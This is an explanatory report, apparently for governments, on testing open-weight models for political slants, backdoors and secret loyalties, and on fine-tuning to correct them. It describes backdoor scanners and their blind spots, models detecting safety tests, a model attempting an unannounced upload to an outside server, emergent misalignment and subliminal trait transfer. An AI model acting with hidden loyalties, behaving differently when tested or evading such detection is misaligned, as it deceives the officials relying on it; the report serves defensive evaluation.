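Suppose a ministry suspects that a model is lenient towards its developer. Staff invent four incidents and ask the model how the government should respond to each, naming the developer in one version and a rival in the other. An assessor who can't see the names scores each recommendation from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (impose the harshest penalty). The scores might be as follows.

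| Invented incident | Developer named | Rival named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of customers' data | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Price rise in the middle of a contract | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Refusal to admit safety inspectors | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Late delivery | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The slant is the average difference, (3 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2 points in the developer's favour. Staff would also need a control, such as the same questions about two companies unconnected with the developer. If those scores also differed by about two points, the model might just be inconsistent. If they barely differed, leniency towards the developer would be a more likely explanation. Four questions are too few for a real test, since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

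Abboud and colleagues used this method on seven open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China, asking each model 800 pairs of questions. The questions described violations of international law, and each pair swapped the aggressor and the victim. An AI judge scored how differently the model had treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. As controls, the researchers used fictional countries and pairs of countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

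All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.11 for a version of Qwen3.5, and in six of the seven models framing contributed most to the gap. In 22.3% of the pairs on countries in conflict or tension, that Qwen model also rejected the premise of the question for one country but not the other. OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model had the lowest overall score on those pairs, partly because it often refused both versions of a question, which is even-handed but gives a minister no advice.

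The method does not detect an omission when the model leaves the same option out of both answers, because the scores will still match. For example, a model that never recommended breaking up any technology company would pass the test in the table.

### American and European models

Western models are slanted too, often in the opposite direction. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, had two American and two Chinese models write letters, reports and other texts about 60 political issues, using 36,000 prompts per model. In English, 40% of the texts by Meta's Llama 3.3 on issues concerning China were mostly or entirely critical, compared with 27% of those by Qwen-3. On issues concerning the United States, 21% to 22% of the American models' texts were favourable, compared with 13% to 14% of the Chinese models' texts. These figures don't show which model is closer to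 the truth, since some issues, such as China's treatment of the Uyghurs, may deserve a critical text. But a European government can't assume that an American model is neutral about the United States.

The developer's country is only a rough guide, though. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 American and 12 Chinese models for help with gaining power or taking it from others, and swapped the countries involved. Both groups were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. The researchers found no sign that the slant followed the developer's country, although they had expected it to. However, they measured only refusals, so a model that helped both sides but gave one of them better advice would have appeared unbiased. Chinese models also differ greatly from one another. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused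 only 13 of the 10,030 questions that R1 had evaded.

### Whether a slant survives a different prompt

One objection to all these measurements is that a model's apparent values change with the prompt. If so, a slant might come from the test, and a copy of the weights would have no fixed values.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence for the first part of this objection. Five models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices between two options. Each model chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as how interesting their cultures are. Changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons between tasks. Rewording the question,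 which was checked on one Llama model, did so in only 10% of cases.

In a second experiment the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or preventing a nuclear war. The overall order hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. But the rates at which a model traded one outcome for another did vary. For the typical pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, but in none when it was a news article or a Reddit post, or when there was no task. So a change of prompt would probably not alter an adviser's view that lives matter more than money, but it would alter its figure for how much money a life is worth.

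The other findings vary in the same way. Qwen 2.5's preference for China persisted in French and Chinese, and through every change Bladon and Bent made to the question's wording. Telling the model to be as neutral as possible reduced the odds of it favouring China from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. When it explained its reasoning before answering, its final choices were almost evenly split. Mistral's attitude to France was negative in English and positive in French, but the English result is unreliable because the model rarely gave a usable answer in that language.

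In Lim and Röttger's study, the language of the prompt affected the answers slightly more than the developer's country did. Among the texts by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that took a side on Chinese issues, most were critical in English and most were favourable in Chinese. However, the difference between American and Chinese models on American issues appeared in both languages. Comparisons between models can therefore be more consistent across languages than a single model's score.

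The second part of the objection is weaker. The weights determine how a model responds to each prompt, so a copy's answers vary with the prompt in the same way as the original's. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that much of this variation comes from pretraining, in which a model learns from forums, newspapers and essays whose authors have different values. A prompt that resembles a forum post may bring out the values common on forums. Leaving out the context doesn't produce a neutral answer. When given no task, all five models ranked richer countries higher than they did on average across the tasks.

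A self-hosting government writes its own prompts, which gives it some influence over which slants appear, but it has to find out what each prompt does. A Dutch ministry that wants briefing notes on trade policy would do better to request paired notes in Dutch, using the system prompt and documents its officials will use, because it would learn little from a model's score on English multiple-choice questions.

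## Hidden behaviour and how far an owner can check for it

The slants described so far appear whenever somebody asks a suitable question. A model could also answer every test question well and misbehave only in circumstances the testers never tried. A ministry that tested such a model with its own paired questions would find nothing wrong, and might then rely on the model for its most sensitive decisions.

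### Slants, backdoors and secret loyalties

A slanted model gives consistently biased advice. For example, if its developer sells cloud computing, it may recommend cloud contracts a little too readily to everyone, and a tester can measure that bias by running enough tests. A backdoor is deliberately planted behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. For example, a model might assess every tender fairly except those for a certain port, where it always recommends the same bidder.

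A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or body. It needs no fixed trigger or response, because the model works out from the context when and how it could help. A model loyal to a company could favour it through answers that each look reasonable by themselves. If a minister asked about a competition bill that would hurt the company, the model might exaggerate the bill's legal risks. If the minister asked months later about the regulator's budget, the model might leave out the option of hiring more inspectors.

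*AI Integrity*, by the American think tank IAPS, ranks systematic bias as the least worrying of the three because standard tests reveal it fairly easily. It considers simple backdoors already feasible. It judged that models at the time lacked the intelligence and situational awareness for a sophisticated secret loyalty, but might soon acquire both. Something similar to a secret loyalty can also arise by accident. In July 2025, Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and xAI acknowledged that this was unintended.

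The developer is the most obvious possible source of hidden behaviour because it controls the training, but an intruder could also tamper with the data or the weights, as could an employee acting without the management's knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, which makes it easier for a single participant to introduce a backdoor. A ministry that downloads a small company's fine-tuned version of Qwen has to trust that company as well as Alibaba.

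Like a slant, hidden behaviour stays in the weights, so it needs no later contact with its creator, and a matching hash doesn't rule it out. Whoever plants a backdoor must foresee the situation in which it will matter, but a capable model with a secret loyalty might identify an opportunity to help its beneficiary in a dispute that began after its training. The beneficiary would then have something close to later influence over the model without any access to the machine.

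### What owning the weights adds

A customer of a closed service can only ask questions and read the answers. An owner can also record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, and change them to see whether the answer changes. The owner can do all of this without the developer learning what was tested.

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed in 2024 that planted behaviour could survive later safety training, and that one kind of training made it harder to detect. Later laboratory results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, which detected when test models were about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a standard measure of how often a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful case as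 more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Such a probe can flag misbehaviour while the model is running, even if nobody knows what triggers it. But nobody has established that it would work on a model whose developer had trained it to resist detection.

Owners can also compare the internals of two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a way to find differences without specifying in advance what to look for. The method found internal patterns linked to alignment with the Chinese government in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, and the researchers measured how these patterns affected answers to 30 neutrally worded questions. Ordinary questions also reveal this inherited slant, so it is an easier case than a backdoor.

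Gaperon, an openly released research model, allows a harder test because its makers planted harmless backdoors in it and disclosed them. One backdoor, planted during pretraining, makes the model switch from English to French. According to *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who already knew the trigger found internal patterns that identified the affected prompts almost perfectly, but turning off many of those patterns rarely stopped the switch. An owner who finds a suspicious pattern may therefore have found a sign of the behaviour but not its cause.

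### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that searches a model's weights for backdoors and needs no prior information about what triggers them or what they do. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains its four steps.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat some of its training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Backdoored models tend to have memorised the planted examples especially well, so fragments of them often appear in the output. The scanner then searches the output for recurring strings of text.

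In the third step, the scanner puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a backdoor. The first is weak attention from the question to the trigger, the text that sets off the hidden behaviour. Attention determines how strongly each part of the text affects the others, so this weakness suggests that the model processes the two almost separately. The second is a fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word. The third is that the model's usual answer becomes much less likely. The scanner combines the three measurements into one score and keeps the ten most suspicious strings.

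Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten strings changes the model's behaviour. For instance, it flags the model if a string makes it give nearly the same reply to 24 different questions. The string need not match the trigger exactly, because Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions often work too.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, and 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that had learned to produce a fixed phrase and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms, but with only 13 clean models, the actual rate could still be as high as about 20%.

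These results are weak evidence of how well the scanner would work on an adviser. Microsoft acknowledges that it works best when a backdoor always produces the same response, and that it may miss other kinds. A model that recommended the wrong bidder would word its advice differently each time, and the researchers did not build a way for the scanner's final step to score slanted recommendations. They also concentrated on fixed triggers, whereas a policy backdoor might respond to a subject however the user phrased it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose backdoor had a broader condition of this kind, and only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. Microsoft also did not test any model as large as the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, almost 50 times as many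 as the largest model in its tests.

Other methods have similar limits. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which situations set off a backdoor when they already knew what it did. They succeeded with simple examples but failed with more realistic ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a method that examines a fine-tuned model's weights directly. In one example, it ranked a piece of the real trigger first out of 49,152 possibilities. But a wider benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, found that some techniques could flag a tampered model but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searchers were more likely to find jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and could mistake one for planted behaviour.

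### Looking for a known hidden objective

Auditing exercises can test both investigators and their tools, because the organisers know what is hidden and can check the findings against it. In one exercise, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, four teams examined a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the unsuccessful team could only question the model. The owner of a typical open-weight model has the weights but not the training data, so they have more access than the unsuccessful team and less than the other three.

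Secret loyalties have proved hard to find by questioning alone. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that auditors who could only question the test models found nothing unless they knew whom the loyalty favoured, and found little even then. They also report that screening the training data picked out planted examples. A ministry could list plausible beneficiaries, such as the developer, its main investors and its home government, and test for loyalty to each by name. That would improve its chances of finding a secret loyalty, but a clean result would still be weak evidence that the model had none.

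The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle using models of a more realistic size. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3 and gave entrants all 671 billion weights of each. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the entrant zxsimon describes first having an automated assistant send the models a wide variety of questions, and lists this among the approaches that didn't quite work.

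The Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that several Chinese models detected safety evaluations and adjusted their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of test awareness. Tests that look like officials' ordinary work should therefore be more informative than obvious ones. Owners can't assume that a cloud company has already done such testing. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, models that Microsoft doesn't sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

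### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The American security company CrowdStrike found behaviour in DeepSeek-R1, a major open-weight model, that looks rather like a backdoor. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers gave the full model 50 programming tasks, using it directly, without the filters on DeepSeek's service. They tried each task with 121 system prompts, most of which described an imaginary customer, and ran every combination five times. Another AI model judged whether the resulting code was secure.

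R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt mentioned no customer, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to the Uyghurs or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong also made its code significantly less secure, although they were irrelevant to the tasks. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, in some cases after planning a complete answer in its reasoning.

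CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of "almost 50%", but it is closer to 43%. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers. The Tibet version produced 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. CrowdStrike compared about 120 versions with the baseline, so chance probably accounts for part of the most striking difference.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate those groups with negative traits, and that this association affected unrelated work. Researchers call such a side effect emergent misalignment. The explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike could not test it because it had no access to the training.

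The finding is also uncertain. Gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes a failure to reproduce it. About 85% of R1's code was rated vulnerable even without sensitive words in the prompt, so the test was probably measuring something different from CrowdStrike's. The researchers had no security background, and CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

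The American consultancy Booz Allen (2026) found a related effect when it tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote less secure code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more flaws. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had the best overall security score of the five, though, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen, which sells AI evaluation services, calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment and does not claim to have found backdoors or deliberate sabotage.

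For an owner, an unintended side effect can be as harmful as deliberate sabotage. If a model gives worse advice whenever a question mentions Taiwan, the minister is badly served whether or not anybody intended it. The cause does affect what to expect next. Nobody chooses when a side effect appears or whom it benefits, and ordinary testing across many subjects has a fair chance of exposing it.

### Whether anyone has found a planted backdoor

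Nobody has publicly shown that a developer secretly planted a backdoor in a major open-weight release. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) summarises reporting by Viola Zhou of Rest of World, who found no documented case in a major Chinese model as of August 2026. IAPS describes a possible exception: a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator got text into DeepSeek R1's training data that later let users bypass its safeguards. If that account is right, an outsider can plant a backdoor in a major model, but the case would not show that DeepSeek had planted one or that the model's policy advice had changed.

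An incident in October 2026 briefly looked like a clearer case. The Canadian AI company Cohere, a competitor of Alibaba, was testing the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a cybersecurity task. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then tried to upload a short placeholder text to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) reports that Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the attempt, such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and it did not recur when Cohere repeated the prompt.

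Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Other researchers thought it was more likely an accident of training. Developers train models to use tools in thousands of simulated workplaces, and if Alibaba's simulations routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same, as Сизов (2026) explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*. Critics also suspected that Cohere had steered the model towards the upload. Blocking outgoing connections stopped the behaviour, but it would do nothing about a hidden behaviour that altered the advice itself.

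The lack of proven cases is somewhat reassuring, because many people examine popular models and a discovery would make the finder famous. But the available tools often miss backdoors that researchers have planted, so the reassurance is limited.

### Published training data as a check

Outsiders can check a model's training data and code for planted material if the developer publishes them. Both are available for Apertus, the Swiss model that Ticino chose, and for OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. An owner can search the data for everything about a disputed border or a particular company, see what the developer filtered out, and read the examples used to teach the model which answers were desirable. Searching costs little compared with training, but the collections are too large for anyone to read in full.

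A search cannot prove that the developer used exactly the data it published, or that nobody altered the weights afterwards. The fullest check is to repeat the training. Rescorla (2026) notes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that a fully open release allows a third party to do this. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or piece of a word, in the data. The larger Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 4.4 million hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost about $9 million to $13 million, before staff and failed attempts. For the 8-billion-weight version that Ticino uses, the same calculation gives $1 million to $1.5 million.

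Even a faithful repeat of the training run would probably not produce identical weights, because large groups of processors add numbers in slightly different orders each time, which changes the rounding. The hashes would then differ, so the owner would have to compare how the two models behave, and might miss a rare hidden behaviour. An owner who had paid for the second run could use that model instead, and would then have to trust the data and code but not the original developer's weights.

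Spot checks are much cheaper. Both projects also publish copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. An owner can start from one copy, repeat the training up to the next, and see whether the result roughly matches the published one. Repeating 1% of the smaller Apertus model's training would cost about $10,000 to $15,000 in computing time. This check would test only that stretch, but a developer who had secretly used other data would not know in advance which stretch an owner would check.

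## Changing the model's values by fine-tuning

An owner who finds a slant in a model can try to train it out without the developer's permission. Fine-tuning can remove the model's most obvious evasions at modest cost. Finding out how much of the slant remains is harder, and the training can introduce new slants.

### How to train a model further

The most direct method is to train on example answers. Staff collect questions, write the answers they want the adviser to give, and run software that adjusts the weights to make each word of those answers more likely. To correct leniency, they might write a few hundred recommendations that treat the developer like any other supplier.

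Policy questions often have no single right answer, but an official can usually say which of two answers is better. Preference training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In a common version, direct preference optimisation, the software compares the model with a copy from before the training. If the preferred answer has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the score for that pair is ln 2 − ln ½, or about 1.39. The software adjusts the weights to raise the score, but makes smaller adjustments as the score grows, which helps to keep the model close to the original. This method is suited to correcting omissions, because the rejected answer can be a good one that leaves out an option.

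Continued pretraining extends the first stage of training with texts that the user chooses, such as court judgments or parliamentary debates. The model picks up knowledge and habits of language from them, but not how to answer a minister's questions, so it usually needs further training on example answers.

Distillation is a cheap way to get thousands of examples because another model writes the answers and staff supply only the questions. In one experiment in Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, generating answers to 20,000 prompts cost about $3, and training a small model on them cost $30.

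Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so many users leave the original weights alone and train a small correction to them. This is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices, and for each matrix W that the user wants to change, the tuned version is

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67.1 million numbers. At a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Each contains 131,072 numbers, so the user trains 262,144 instead of 67.1 million, or about 0.4%. A condenses the 8,192 values that enter the matrix into 16, and B turns those 16 into 8,192 adjustments to what comes out. B normally starts as all zeros, so at the beginning the model behaves exactly as before.

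Staff can store A and B in a separate file and get the original model back by leaving them out. They can't remove the developer's own post-training this way. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) rejects the idea that such training is a removable filter on a neutral core.

Some developers also publish the base model from before post-training, and a government could post-train that itself. Bladon and Bent found that the base version of Qwen 2.5 had no clear preference about China, which supports this approach, but Conmy found considerable Chinese censorship in the base version of a newer Qwen model. Turning a base model into a competent adviser is also a much bigger job than correcting a finished one.

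### Perplexity's correction of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known attempt to remove a model's slant is R1 1776, which the American AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity trained this version of DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions the original evaded. The company's experts first identified about 300 topics that China censors. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, the company then built a system to detect those topics in several languages, used it to select 40,000 user prompts, and gathered factual answers to train on.

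Perplexity tested the fine-tuned model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and AI judges to estimate how likely it was to evade a question or sanitise its answer. *R1 1776*, Perplexity's official description of the model, calls it "unbiased" and says that it performed on a par with the original in mathematics and reasoning. A chart in *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* compares the two models on four standard tests of general knowledge, reading and mathematics.

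eWeek describes how the two models answered a question about the effect of Taiwan's independence on Nvidia's share price. R1 made no forecast and repeated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 gave a detailed financial analysis, which mentioned that China might retaliate against American companies with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. A finance ministry could do something with the second answer.

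All this is good evidence that fine-tuning can stop evasions on many topics without much loss of ability, although Perplexity designed the censorship tests itself. But when an outside developer known as xlr8harder put 50 politically sensitive requests to several models in English and Chinese, R1 1776 refused many of the Chinese ones, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*.

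Another gap came from quantisation, a common way to reduce a model's memory use by storing each weight with fewer bits. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared 16-bit and 8-bit copies of a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics that the 16-bit copy answered. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, it apologised and declined. Perplexity had evaluated the unquantised model during development, but its public service ran the quantised one until the company fixed the problem in April 2025. The test by xlr8harder came before that fix, so quantisation may account for some of the Chinese refusals.

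A plausible explanation is that the correction consisted of small changes to the weights, which rounding partly erased. A ministry with limited hardware would probably compress its model too. It would need to test the compressed copy, because a good result from the full version may not hold for the compressed one.

### Facts the model hides and facts it never learned

Correcting a model's answers is much easier when it has already learned the facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects censored in China, ten times each, and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. They then fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, such as an assistant admitting that its previous answer was deceptive. Across its ten answers to each question, the smaller model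 got 26% of the facts right before this training and 73% after it. None of the examples concerned China, so the model must have learned those facts earlier.

No technique in the study, including this one, eliminated false answers. But training on ordinary chat examples also made the models more truthful, which suggests that almost any further training can weaken some of the censorship.

Fine-tuning helps less with things a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts on a hazardous area of biology from the pretraining data and then tried to teach the models the subject. The models still showed substantial resistance to this training after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues saw this resistance as a safety benefit, but a government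 fine-tuning a model faces the same obstacle if censorship has kept accounts of a protest or a famine out of the pretraining data.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it less reliable. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) cites research which found that models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning and make up more false information as they learn them. Câmara's company develops its own language models and so benefits from doubts about fine-tuning other developers' models, but the research is independent of the company. It is usually better to add the missing material to the adviser's document collection. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' study could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt.

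### The pull of earlier training

Ji, Wang and colleagues argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025) that fine-tuned models also tend to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour when they are trained further. They saved copies of a model at successive stages of training and found it easier to train a late copy back to an earlier state than to train an early copy forward. In another experiment, they trained models to produce positive text and then trained them on negative text. The models that had received more positive training lost its effects faster once the negative training began. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Their explanation is that a few thousand fine-tuning examples have little influence compared with the trillions of words used in pretraining.

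If the developer added the slant in post-training, as seems true of Qwen 2.5's preference for China, a government's correction pushes the model in a direction it already tends to go. That would also fit the finding that ordinary chat examples made Qwen3 more truthful. If the slant came from pretraining, the correction works against this tendency, and later training for an unrelated purpose, such as teaching the adviser the ministry's house style, could bring the slant back. Staff should therefore repeat their tests after every round of training.

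### National versions of Gemma

A government might use a model that somebody has already adapted to its language and culture instead of correcting one itself. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) examined whether such a model also reflects the country's view of a conflict. It compared the 12-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 with three fine-tuned descendants. Lapa is oriented towards Ukraine, Saiga is oriented towards Russia, and MamayLM was made by a Bulgarian institute for Ukrainian use.

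The researchers chose ten disputes on which Russian disinformation contradicts the factual record, such as whether Ukraine is a distinct nation and what happened at Bucha. They asked each model, in English, Ukrainian and Russian, to divide 100% between the factual position and the Russian narrative. In one version of the prompt they asked for a careful ranking of the arguments, and in the other for a quick, conversational reply.

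The Ukrainian model, Lapa, was least resistant to the Russian narratives. When the prompt was in Russian and asked for careful analysis, Lapa gave the factual position an average of 50.5%, compared with 70% for the original Gemma, 77.5% for MamayLM and 78% for the Russian model, Saiga. On the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", Lapa gave the factual position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. Both models listed much the same facts, but Saiga labelled the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa presented them as a respectable school of history.

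These differences were larger in Ukrainian and Russian than in English, but their direction did not change. With the analytical prompt, Lapa's average was 9.5 points below the mean of the four models in English, 12 points below in Ukrainian and 18.5 points below in Russian. Saiga's was 5.5, 7 and 9 points above the mean. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, the original Gemma gave the factual position 35% after a careful analysis but 75% in a quick reply.

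Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa learned mainly from everyday and literary Ukrainian, with little political history, and relied on Gemma's own Russian-language material when asked in Russian. Saiga may have learned from Russian texts that rebut the propaganda. Both explanations are conjecture, because Kamińska and Klynina did not examine either model's training data. The percentages are also a rough measure. Gemma answered 35% just after writing that the evidence for the factual position was stronger. Still, the result is a clear reason not to choose an adviser by the nationality of whoever tuned it.

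### Slants that come with the training answers

Correcting a model's values by fine-tuning requires example answers. Another developer's model can write them quickly, but that model has values too. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes a test of ten commercial models in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). The models refused 34% of requests for criticism of governments that restrict freedom, compared with 14% of such requests about more permissive governments. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A ministry that used either model to correct a Chinese model's Chinese-language answers might teach it a milder version of the same slant.

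In Casademunt and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples made Qwen3 more truthful, but using DeepSeek's answers to the same questions made it less truthful. Fine-tuning can also change which company a model says made it. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that the open model OLMo 3, after training on GPT-4o's answers, said in seven of eight replies to one question that it worked for OpenAI. After training on answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it named Anthropic equally often. Training on answers from three other models, including DeepSeek-V3, had little effect.

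Reading the training answers will not always reveal the problem. In an experiment described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025, later published in *Nature*), a teacher model that liked owls wrote only sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to like owls too. The effect also occurred with computer code and written reasoning, and with worse traits, so filtering out bad content "might be insufficient", according to the paper. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, found that weakened safety training could pass from teacher to student through harmless examples in the same way.

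The effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model, according to the summary published by Anthropic. A plausible reason is that two copies of one model store a trait in the same weights, so learning to imitate the teacher on any subject moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The same adjustments would not transfer the trait to a model with a different starting point. A team that corrects one Qwen model with answers from another built on the same base therefore risks passing on the teacher's other traits, a risk it would avoid with an unrelated teacher.

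A July 2026 study by the San Francisco company CTGT fits this condition. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-OSS, then tested whether the fine-tuned versions also showed DeepSeek's political censorship. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, by the company's founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes a test of 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a prompt about China with one about a comparable subject elsewhere, for example the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human scores. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for China differed from its scores for the other subjects by 45 points. The gap for each fine-tuned version of GPT-OSS was within one point of the original model's.

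The headline of Albergotti (2026), *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, overstates the study. GPT-OSS never had the censorship, so there was nothing to undo. The study tested whether a slant spreads from teacher to student. It used one teacher, one family of students, only financial training material and, according to CTGT's write-up, just 220 training prompts. It did not establish why the slant failed to spread. CTGT also sells distilled models, although it says they do not use Chinese models.

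Conmy got the opposite result. Conmy trained a small Llama base model on Qwen3.5's answers to 20,000 general prompts, after removing the four prompts that a filter flagged as touching on sensitive Chinese subjects. The Llama model still denied about 35% of the documented facts in Casademunt and colleagues' questions, compared with about 1% before the training. The two models don't share a base model, so subliminal learning in its original form is an unlikely explanation. Follow-up work by others suggests that general political content in the remaining answers may be responsible.

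The two findings are compatible. CTGT's student was trained on a small number of finance problems, and OpenAI had already trained it to answer political questions. Conmy's student was trained on a wide range of material and had no settled way of answering questions beforehand. Either difference could explain why only Conmy's student acquired the slant. A firm that distils a Chinese model for a narrow technical task probably has little reason to worry, but one that uses it to teach a base model to be a general adviser has good reason to.

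Deleting the suspicious examples may not help. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained one Gemini model on answers from another with a different starting point, and the student picked up odd habits, such as doubting that the year was 2026. Dropping the prompts that mentioned dates, about 7% of the total, had almost no effect on this doubt, but it disappeared when a different model answered those prompts. Conmy saw something similar after adding 660 questions about China to the 20,000 general prompts. The student's rate of denial fell to about 5% with honest answers from Google's Gemma and rose to 48% with Qwen's own answers. Correction data should therefore include good answers on contested subjects, because otherwise the teacher's answers on other subjects determine what the student says about them.

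Staff can write those answers themselves, which keeps out other developers' values but introduces the staff's own. A leader could use the same method to train an adviser that always agrees.

### Side effects

Training a model on a narrow subject can alter its behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley, Tan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to programming. In some, it argued that AI should enslave humanity. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent malice rather than the code.

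Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. It occurred in models with as few as half a billion weights, and a rank-1 correction matrix was enough to cause it. Low-rank adaptation therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, even though it trains few weights.

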